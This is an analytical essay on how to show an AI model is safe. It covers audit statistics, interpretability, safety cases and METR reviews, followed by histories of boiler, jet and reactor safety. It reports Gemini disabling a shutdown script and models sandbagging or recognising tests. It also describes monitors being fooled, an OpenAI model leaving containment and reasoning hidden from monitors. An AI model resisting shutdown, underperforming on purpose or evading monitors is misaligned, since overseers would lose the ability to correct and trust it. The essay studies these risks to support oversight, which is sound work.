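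A more serious worry is that the research gives developers better tools. Chen and colleagues' system proposes a training method, tries it and keeps what raises a score, and this procedure is not specific to safety. Anthropic has published the code, so someone could use it to improve a model's programming skills. Progress there might be faster, since Chen and colleagues expect feedback on capability to be easier to get than feedback on alignment. They disqualified methods that reduced a model's abilities, but not methods that increased them. Successful repairs may also let companies release powerful models they would otherwise have held back.

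Defenders of safety research can reply that much of what it finds has little other use. Knowing which feature makes GPT-4o talk like a villain does not help anyone build a model that programs better. Anthropic left the boundary tasks out of Mythos 5 partly because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, which suggests it did not see them as a way to increase capability. Safety research is also so much smaller than capability research that it may barely change the pace of capability progress, while its repairs make a real difference. This reply works well for narrow repairs such as inoculation prompting, but it is much weaker for automated research, where the same tool can serve either purpose and the commercial rewards favour capability.

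## Can partial understanding show that a model is safe?

One reproducible example is enough to show that a model has a dangerous fault. To show that it has none, an auditor would have to rule out every kind of fault, including kinds nobody has thought of, in every situation where the model might be used. Someone who understands only part of the model can't do that. An audit that finds no faults can only lower the estimated probability that one exists, by an amount that depends on what share of faults the audit would have caught.

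### What a clean audit is worth

Take an invented example. Suppose that 5% of new models have a dangerous fault, and that an audit catches 60% of the faulty models but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are faulty, and the audit catches 30 of them and misses 20. Of the 950 sound models, it flags 95 and passes 855. So 875 models pass, and 20 of those, or about 2.3%, are faulty. The general formula is

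P(fault, given a clean audit) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Here p is the probability of a fault before the audit, c is the catch rate and a is the rate of false alarms.

The clean audit has cut the risk by slightly more than half. To get the probability down to 0.1%, a developer would need an audit that catches about 98.3% of faulty models. Reducing false alarms hardly helps, since even with none, the probability after a clean audit would be 2.1%.

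Only 30 of the 125 flagged models, or 24%, are faulty, so a flag is weaker evidence than it sounds. But unlike a clean audit, it gives investigators something to follow up. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, researchers knew from the mentions of Russian what to search for in the training data.

Developers could run several audits. Five audits with these error rates would reduce the probability to about 0.09% if their errors were independent, though they would also flag 41% of sound models at least once. Independence is hard to achieve, because five sets of test conversations will tend to miss the same faults, and a model that recognises one set as a test will probably recognise the rest. An internal check may miss different faults, which is a good reason to look inside a model even when testing its behaviour is cheaper. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind counts such "decorrelated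 evidence" among the advantages of interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025.

### Why nobody knows the catch rate

Researchers can estimate an audit's catch rate by planting faults in models and counting how many the auditors find. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 98.3%, they would have to plant about 175 faults and the auditors would have to find them all. If the auditors missed one, the researchers would have to plant about 275 for the same confidence. In Anthropic's exercise, researchers planted only one fault, the hidden objective.

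The planted faults would also have to resemble the ones that training produces by accident. Nobody can draw a random sample of accidental faults, because any sample leaves out the ones that auditors miss.

A model may also hide a fault. Anthropic warned in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand how the company monitors them better, than its researchers believe. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company is especially concerned about this in combination with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A person might instruct the model to do this, or it might choose to, for instance to improve its chances of release or to be monitored less.

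Concealment matters more than the average catch rate suggests. Suppose that a third of faulty models hide the fault, and that the audit catches 20% of these and 80% of the rest. The overall catch rate is still 60%, as in the first example. But hidden faults, which should worry people most, make up two thirds of the faults that the audit misses, compared with a third of all faults before the audit.

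The starting figure of 5% is no easier to establish. If one model in five had a dangerous fault, the same clean audit would still leave a 10% chance that the model had one. Developers have no long record of similar models to estimate the true figure from, and each new model differs from the last.

This may be why Anthropic states its conclusions in words. In the August report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Words avoid false precision, but they also make it hard for an outsider to tell how much the estimate has changed or what evidence would change it again.

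### Complete understanding or useful understanding

Some researchers hope to account for everything a model computes, so that they wouldn't have to estimate how many faults they had missed. According to *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, such "ambitious" interpretability might, for example, provide certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs.

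Nanda's team used to pursue this goal and now considers it far out of reach, but doesn't rule it out. Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

His team's alternative, called pragmatic interpretability, starts from a problem that matters for safety. Researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the real one. A proxy is good if success on it would convince them that they had made progress. They first try the methods that take the least effort, including ones that don't look inside the model.

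The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example. The researchers gave the model a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down partway through. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they changed the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining its activations.

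That is a convincing diagnosis of one behaviour in one set-up. It doesn't show that the model would accept being shut down in other circumstances, and Nanda's team doesn't claim it does. The team also warns that researchers can work too hard on a proxy and lose sight of the real problem. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

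Critics object to the pragmatic approach on several grounds. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what the approach offers in place of guarantees, and whether it does more than strengthen the safety methods developers already have. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that measuring success by results drives out the understanding the field exists to provide. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and under this approach it has to compete with less demanding methods on the measures that suit them, so only the work that improves a score continues.

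Another critic, replying to Nanda's team, doubts that researchers can plan breakthroughs at all. The critic argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. The team concedes that this may be right. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they want some of it to continue. They think researchers already do too much of it, because many find it the most appealing kind of work. They recommend checking after about two weeks whether a line of research is making progress.

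Others reject the critic's premise that only a breakthrough would help. One of them points out that most progress comes from small improvements, and that a series of them could substantially reduce the risk from AI without solving the whole problem.

The critics are right that pragmatic interpretability won't guarantee that a model is safe. It can help catch more of the faults that people think to look for, and a few that nobody anticipated. This limit is a good reason to want complete understanding, but it isn't evidence that researchers can reach it before they need it. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, argues for continuing to pursue complete understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two, arguing that each is right about something important but also misses something.

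### The neuron for cats and cars

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which gave the ambitious side some support. He had helped establish the view that neural networks are hard to read, but now thinks that he and others misread the evidence.

The view goes back to a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 Google model that recognises images. The neuron was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Cammarata and his colleagues presented it as an example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Researchers came to explain such cases by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons, in which the first and second together might mean "cat" and the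 first and third together might mean "chair". If networks work like this, a single neuron is the wrong unit to study. Sparse autoencoders were a way to find better units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used them to extract features from a very small language model.

When Cammarata looked at the neuron again, he concluded that it detects a V shape. A cat's face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. On 30 October he revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

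According to Cammarata, a neuron starts by responding to one concept and comes to respond to related ones during training. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. An observer who saw only the finished neuron might well think its meanings were unrelated.

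In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. After using newer AI tools on a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, he looked at "neuron poles", which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

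It is hard to decide what counts as one meaning, because a researcher who is free to choose a broad enough description can find something in common between almost any two things. This is a bigger problem for the GPT-2 figure than the sample size. With 500 neurons, chance alone would put the true figure between about 66% and 74%. The figures are also hard to compare. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not like for like, because the models and methods differ.

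Some readers were much more enthusiastic. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers, including Gao, were generally calmer, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model results preliminary, and he had not yet published the accompanying technical paper.

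Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks that Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of the examples still mix unrelated things. His other objection, which matters more for safety, is that researchers may know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the neurons do together. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one for socks.

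Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and researchers have a 90% chance of describing each one correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they have only a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. In a model with a million neurons, the unexplained 3% would be 30,000 neurons, easily enough to contain a fault.

Cammarata would dispute the assumption of independence. He compares the work to a crossword, where each correct answer limits what the others can be, so a mistake in one description should show up when it doesn't fit its neighbours. He suggests that it may be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. If he is right, the catch rate could rise quickly as more of the network is described. He calls the idea that understanding the whole network might be most of what safety needs "highly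 speculative". A good test would be whether people given only his descriptions of neurons can predict a model's behaviour in situations they haven't seen, or find a fault that someone else has planted.

### Combining weak evidence in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer has to show only that a model is safe enough for a stated use, not that it has no dangerous fault. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to training as well as release, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" there means that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

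Suppose a company wants to let a model write and run code on its internal systems. The main claim in its safety case might be that the model won't cause a catastrophe by sabotaging those systems. The company could support this claim with behavioural tests showing that the model rarely attempts sabotage, and with evidence from the model's internals showing that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the tests. Monitoring should catch attempts that still happen, and containment (for example, keeping the model away from the internet and its own weights) should limit the damage from any that monitoring misses.

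None of these has to be perfect. Take the 2.3% probability of a fault that remained after the clean audit. If a faulty model would get past the monitor 10% of the time, and past the containment 10% of the time, the probability of a serious failure is

0.023 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00023

or about 0.02%. That is well below 0.1%, with no single check that catches 98.3% of anything. It is the best argument that partial understanding can be enough.

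But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A model that can fool an audit is probably better than average at fooling a monitor. If such a model gets past the monitor half the time and the containment a fifth of the time, the probability is ten times as high, at about 0.23%. The company's safeguards and audit result would be the same, and its safety case would look just as thorough.

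The Mythos 5 incident is a real case of this. The model's written reasoning misled the monitor that Anthropic tested on the incident, so the model's mistaken account of its situation weakened a safeguard against that mistake. The quality of a safety case depends on whether someone has looked for connections like this, which no single test would reveal.

Containment also depends on how quickly people respond to alerts. When an OpenAI model got out of containment and reached a public chatbot in September, people took far longer to stop the run than the monitor took to raise the alert. A safety case that assumed an immediate response would have been wrong even though the monitor worked.

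### When the chain of thought becomes less informative

Many of these safeguards rely on models writing down their reasoning. Nanda's team diagnosed Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning. Monitors also use this reasoning, and most developers can get evidence from it much more easily than from activations.

An experiment by METR shows how much may depend on whether monitors can read a model's reasoning. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) therefore concludes that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool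 the monitors.

That conclusion holds only while a model has to plan in writing. If a model could plan the attack without writing anything revealing, the modest effort would be the more relevant part of the result.

This protection shows signs of weakening. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than its predecessor's. In autumn 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI agents might now be able to hide their visible reasoning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile că ar putea*, which relays a report by Business Insider. A safety case has to cover what a model could do, whether or not the model does it. If the case rests on the claim that a model can't conceal a plan, evidence that it can is enough to undermine the case.

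A less informative chain of thought strengthens the case for interpretability, because activations become the main remaining source of evidence about what a model is planning. It also makes interpretability harder to check, because researchers often judge whether a reading of the activations is plausible by comparing it with what the model wrote. When Anthropic's investigators studied the Mythos 5 incident, they still trusted the written reasoning more than the activation readings.

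### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. Anthropic has therefore let METR review several of its arguments. The reviews are useful evidence of how well such arguments stand up to an informed reader.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds that Anthropic mostly represented its evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

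METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's reviewers, who had also seen non-public material, write in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that they "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". This is a criticism of the argument and doesn't imply that they thought the conclusion was false.

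Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's argument about misalignment is more formal than the other two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR's October review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

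That kind of agreement is more reassuring about the models Anthropic had at the time than about later ones. A company will reuse its method on later models, which may be more dangerous, and if the method is weak, a low risk estimate for one of them could look just as well supported.

Anthropic also decides how much review it gets. Under its current safety policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months and will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads this as a plan the company can change, and concludes that the arrangement ultimately depends on trust.

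### What evaluators inside a company could add

A reviewer can check whether a document's conclusions follow from its evidence, but may have no way to discover that a safeguard it describes was switched off. Anthropic's August report disclosed such a failure. The company uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A safety case that relied on the filters during that time would have assumed a protection that was missing from some of the company's own traffic.

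In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies have outside evaluators working inside them, and committed Anthropic to the practice. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could do several things that a reader of reports can't. They could attack the safeguards, as METR's researcher did with Anthropic's monitors, and check that the filters are running. With access to activations and training data, they could repeat the internal audits and try other methods. They could also see models before release, which matters because the summer's break-ins happened during testing, when the public didn't know what the companies were running.

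METR has already tried two versions of closer access. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader could therefore follow most of the reasoning.

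The second attempt examined a single company in more depth but gave the public less to check. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They saw internal measurements of training, test results for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts, and they interviewed employees, according to a German version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they concluded AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

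METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. It said the information could help other AI developers. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, especially since much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in more than one way and METR's own researchers are very unsure how to put it together.

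Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, because publishing the details of faster AI research could speed up its rivals. But with such redactions, the public would have to trust embedded evaluators as well as a company that profits from releasing its models. Those evaluators would depend on the company for access, and they may know of a serious problem that they can describe only in general terms. If they could publish their conclusion and say how much of the evidence was missing, as METR did, outsiders would at least know when to press for more. If the company could also remove the conclusion, outsiders could learn very little from a favourable report.

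## How did engineering learn to control dangerous machines?

The safety case came to AI from older industries, which developed such methods partly because their machines had killed people. People travelled on steamboats and pressurised jets, and lived near nuclear reactors, before engineers knew how often these machines would fail or, in some cases, why.

Steamboats became much safer without much help from thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, so the history is less tidy than optimists about interpretability suggest when they compare AI with the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, but thermodynamics took shape only around 1850, and these optimists expect science to catch up with neural networks in the same way. The comparison is older than today's AI. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson,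 applied it to ordinary programs.

### Steamboat boilers

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Some of the engineers who ran the boilers had trained for only three months. They knew that explosions tended to follow low water, but not why. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. As the water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed iron and weakened it. A popular theory held instead that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded.

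Congress took up the problem of boiler explosions in 1824, after one on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour. Members discussed banning high-pressure engines, but they had little time and almost no information about boilers, and the proposal failed, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A ban might have left much of the problem unsolved, since up to 1832 explosions of low-pressure boilers had injured more people than those of high-pressure boilers.

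In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians generally consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry outside the city. The team showed that water did not turn into explosive gas and that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. It also found that pumping water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and that more water lowered it further, which disproved the belief that the pressure would jump.

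These results had little immediate effect on steamboats. The Institute's journal published them, but only 500 separate copies were printed. The Institute had also drafted a bill, but someone crossed out a key part of it before Congress legislated, according to a summary of a book by Brockmann. In April 1838 another steamboat, the *Moselle*, exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, which prompted Congress to pass the first federal safety law. The law required an inspection every six months but didn't specify what inspectors should check. Inspectors' only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and even an honest look at a boiler revealed little about its strength.

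A second law, passed in 1852, was much more specific. It created a federal inspection service, whose inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test does little harm. The law also limited the working pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew couldn't tamper with it, and let inspectors license engineers.

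Langlois and colleagues compared explosions with the distance that passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers. Averaging their yearly rates gives about 4.4 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1825–29, 0.9 in 1847–51 and 0.2 in 1856–60. The 1838 law had no detectable effect, but the rate fell by about 80% before the second law, as boilermakers made many small improvements, including a separate pump that kept water flowing while the boat was at the dock. After the second law, the rate averaged a little over a third of the level projected from the earlier trend.

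Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its rules did. Their statistics don't establish this, because their model has no measure of research, only a steady trend over time that could equally reflect better craftsmanship or more careful owners. In 1849, the Patent Office distributed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings, but Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant sudden improvement starting in 1848 or 1850. The evidence that the 1852 law improved safety is stronger. But the law's pressure test relied on the idea, supported by the experiments, that boilers burst because their metal is too weak. The test would make much less sense if they burst because hydrogen explodes inside them.

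Public pressure played a large part in this. It overcame three obstacles described in *Gently Down the Stream* (2002): the owners' opposition, disagreement about the causes, and doubts about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to act. People responded more to the shock of particular disasters than to the overall risk, which was falling. Per mile, that risk was about the same as the risk of car travel for most of the twentieth century. The pressure led to one nearly useless law and one effective law, which told inspectors exactly what to do.

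The 1852 law did not cover boilers in factories. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities* reported that hundreds of high-pressure boilers stood in the cellars of New York workshops, and called for keeping them out of public buildings and factories. In 1897 an insurance company that inspected boilers counted 365 explosions across the country, an average of one a day. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first national boiler code in 1915, and states later wrote such standards into law. By then thermodynamics was more than half a century old, but having a good theory of steam had not stopped people from building and running bad boilers.

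### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It flew at over 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold in about 50% more pressure than usual. The pressure stretched the cabin's metal skin on every flight. Metal stretched repeatedly can develop small cracks, which grow until it breaks under a load it once carried safely. Engineers call this fatigue. They had begun to worry about it in wings, but until mid-1952 they did not realise that pressurised cabins needed special precautions.

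British rules called for testing a cabin at one and a third times its working pressure, and de Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin at up to twice the working pressure. Both the company and the regulator believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, while regulators were drafting new fatigue rules, de Havilland took the front section it had already tested and pressurised it about 16,000 more times. The section cracked at the corner of a window after some 18,000 pressurisations in all. The company expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights in its lifetime, so the margin looked ample.

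On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet passenger services at once. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator decided that fire was the most likely cause. De Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 pressurisations had removed any doubt about fatigue in the cabin, and engineers modified other parts of the aircraft. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) quotes a letter in which the regulator's chairman wrote that these changes were meant to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". He acknowledged that nobody had found a definite cause.

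BOAC resumed Comet flights on 23 March, six days after announcing an order for twenty Comet 4s, a newer version, according to the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1954*. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. This time the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness and did not restore it based on guesses about the cause.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, had to find the cause. Its director, Arnold Hall, had a tank built around a complete Comet. Engineers filled the cabin and the tank with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to reproduce the pressure of a flight, while machinery flexed the wings to imitate gusts. If they had used air, a burst cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

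| Comet | Pressurised flights before the cabin failed |
|---|---|
| Naples accident | 900 |
| Elba accident | 1,290 |
| Farnborough tank | 3,060 (1,230 real and 1,830 simulated) |

In the tank, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Measurements then showed that the stress there was much higher than the designers had believed.

The regulator's chief technical officer, Tye, was not fully convinced. He thought it unlikely that two aircraft would both fail after about 1,000 flights if 3,060 was a typical lifetime. The investigators replied that, under high stress, some structures last at least nine times as long as others built to the same drawings. The lifetimes of the three Comets differed by a factor of only 3.4.

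The wreckage provided better evidence. The navy searched the seabed with underwater television cameras and eventually recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft. Hall's team dropped wooden models from a balloon to see how the pieces of a broken Comet would fall, which helped explain where the wreckage had landed. A new search further back along the flight path brought up part of the cabin roof, including two small windows for radio aerials. The break had started there, and experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a nearby bolt hole. The court accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba accident. The investigators had too little wreckage from Naples to be certain, and said only that the same explanation appeared to apply.

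The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history by the US aviation regulator, traces the error in the 1953 test to earlier tests on the same section. To prove that the cabin was strong, de Havilland had tested the section at twice the working pressure. This changed the metal at the corners of the windows and accidentally made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had never gone through this, so the test section lasted longer than they did.

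In 1956 British rules began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that hadn't already been through strength tests. De Havilland had tried to work out how long each important part would last. Boeing and other manufacturers were adopting a different approach. They assumed that some parts would crack, and designed the structure so that other parts would carry the load and stop the crack from spreading. Modern rules combine the two approaches with regular inspections. An engineer who designs an aircraft this way doesn't have to predict exactly where the first crack will appear.

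By April 1954, BOAC's Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, and three had broken up in the air, about one for every 8,000 hours. An Indian inquiry blamed the earliest of these accidents, near Calcutta in 1953, on a storm. Large airliners now have fewer than one fatal accident per million flights. The Comet inquiry deserves only part of the credit, because engines, navigation and training also improved. Fatigue remained a danger, as in 1988, when an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage in flight.

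At the inquiry, a senior judge advised by three technical experts heard evidence in public, and representatives of Italy and South Africa took part. De Havilland helped with the tests and accepted the result. Its competitors could learn from its mistake because the International Civil Aviation Organization also included the findings in a digest of accidents, which Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYY, Thursday 8 April 1954* cites.

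The public followed the case closely. In October the newsreel *Testing the Comet* (1954) showed audiences the tank and praised the investigation as a feat of scientific detection. But public pressure seems to have mattered less than it did for steamboats, because BOAC stopped flying its Comets immediately after each crash. The worst decision was to resume flights in March, which the airline, the regulator and the government's safety advisers all supported.

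### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Designers of nuclear reactors wanted to know the risk of a disaster before one happened, but they had too little operating experience to estimate it well. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for a total of about 200 years without melting their fuel. If each reactor had a one in 67 chance of a meltdown every year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

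Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the more common failures that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches where each safety system could work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to its possible causes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The fuel then melts if the emergency cooling fails, and radioactive material escapes if the containment building fails too, which happens in one meltdown out of ten. The emergency cooling has two pumps. Each fails one time in 100, and either is enough on its own. Both need the same power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. The fault tree gives the chance that the cooling fails:

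0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

The event tree then gives the chance of a release per reactor-year:

0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 = 0.00000011

With the power supply included, the estimated chance of failure is about one in nine million. If the analyst forgets the power supply, the estimate is one in 100 million. If the analyst includes the power supply and also remembers that one careless maintenance crew could disable both pumps, and that this happens one time in 100, the estimate is one in 900,000. The pumps are equally reliable in all three versions. A long list of accurate failure rates can still give a very misleading total if the analyst leaves out one shared cause.

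The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, had wanted such numbers for years, hoping to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. A 1957 report had described the harm a major accident might do, but could offer only experts' guesses at its probability. An update in 1965 found that larger reactors could do even more harm. A contractor then produced probabilities so low that the AEC didn't believe them, and the AEC decided not to publish the update. In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator critical of nuclear power, asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study (Bartel, *WASH-1400*, 2016).

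Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the new study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, published it as WASH-1400, or the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its summary put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. It also estimated that, with 100 reactors, an accident that killed 1,000 or more people would be about as likely as a meteorite killing that many in an American city. The summary gave the uncertainty in these probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

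Critics objected most to that claim of precision. At the request of a congressional committee chairman, the NRC appointed a panel under the physicist Hal Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the panel praised the method, particularly the fault trees, but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Rasmussen's team had examined only two reactors in detail, had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and had been too optimistic about how quickly people could evacuate. The panel also thought the summary claimed far more than the analysis supported. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

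Two months later, on 28 March, part of the fuel melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A pump failure had shut the reactor down, and a maintenance problem kept the backup pumps from working. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it, but the controls indicated that the valve had closed. The operators did not realise what was happening and eventually turned off the pumps that were circulating the remaining water through the reactor.

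Rasmussen's team had warned about accidents of this kind. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks mattered much more than experts had thought. The Lewis panel had also called for more attention to small leaks and human error. Very little radiation reached the public, which fitted the study's prediction that most meltdowns would do limited harm outside the plant. Wellock's (2021) history of the project, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, concludes that the accident restored the study's credibility.

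That is fair for the method but less so for the headline figure. If American reactors had run for about 400 years in total by then, a rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years would have given only a 2% chance of even one. At the top of the study's stated range, one in 4,000, the chance would have been about 10%. One accident can't show that the estimate was wrong, but it made the figure harder to believe. But forty years later Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel, thought the study had missed no important sequence of events and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

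The accident also showed that a correct warning achieves little if nobody acts on it in time. The study had identified small leaks as a danger more than three years earlier. It had also warned about a complete loss of electrical power, but the NRC did not issue a rule on that until 1988. In 1995 the NRC formally endorsed the use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation. The rate of nuclear accidents fell sharply after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, probably because of better technology and working practices, and has stayed roughly constant since, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*.

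Some critics still distrust numerical risk estimates. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the physicist M.V. Ramana in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. He doubts one manufacturer's claim that its reactor would damage its core only once in 1.6 million years. Nobody can check such a figure against experience. A fault tree is more reliable for finding the weakest part of a plant than for calculating exactly how safe the whole plant is.

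### Which of these conditions does AI share?

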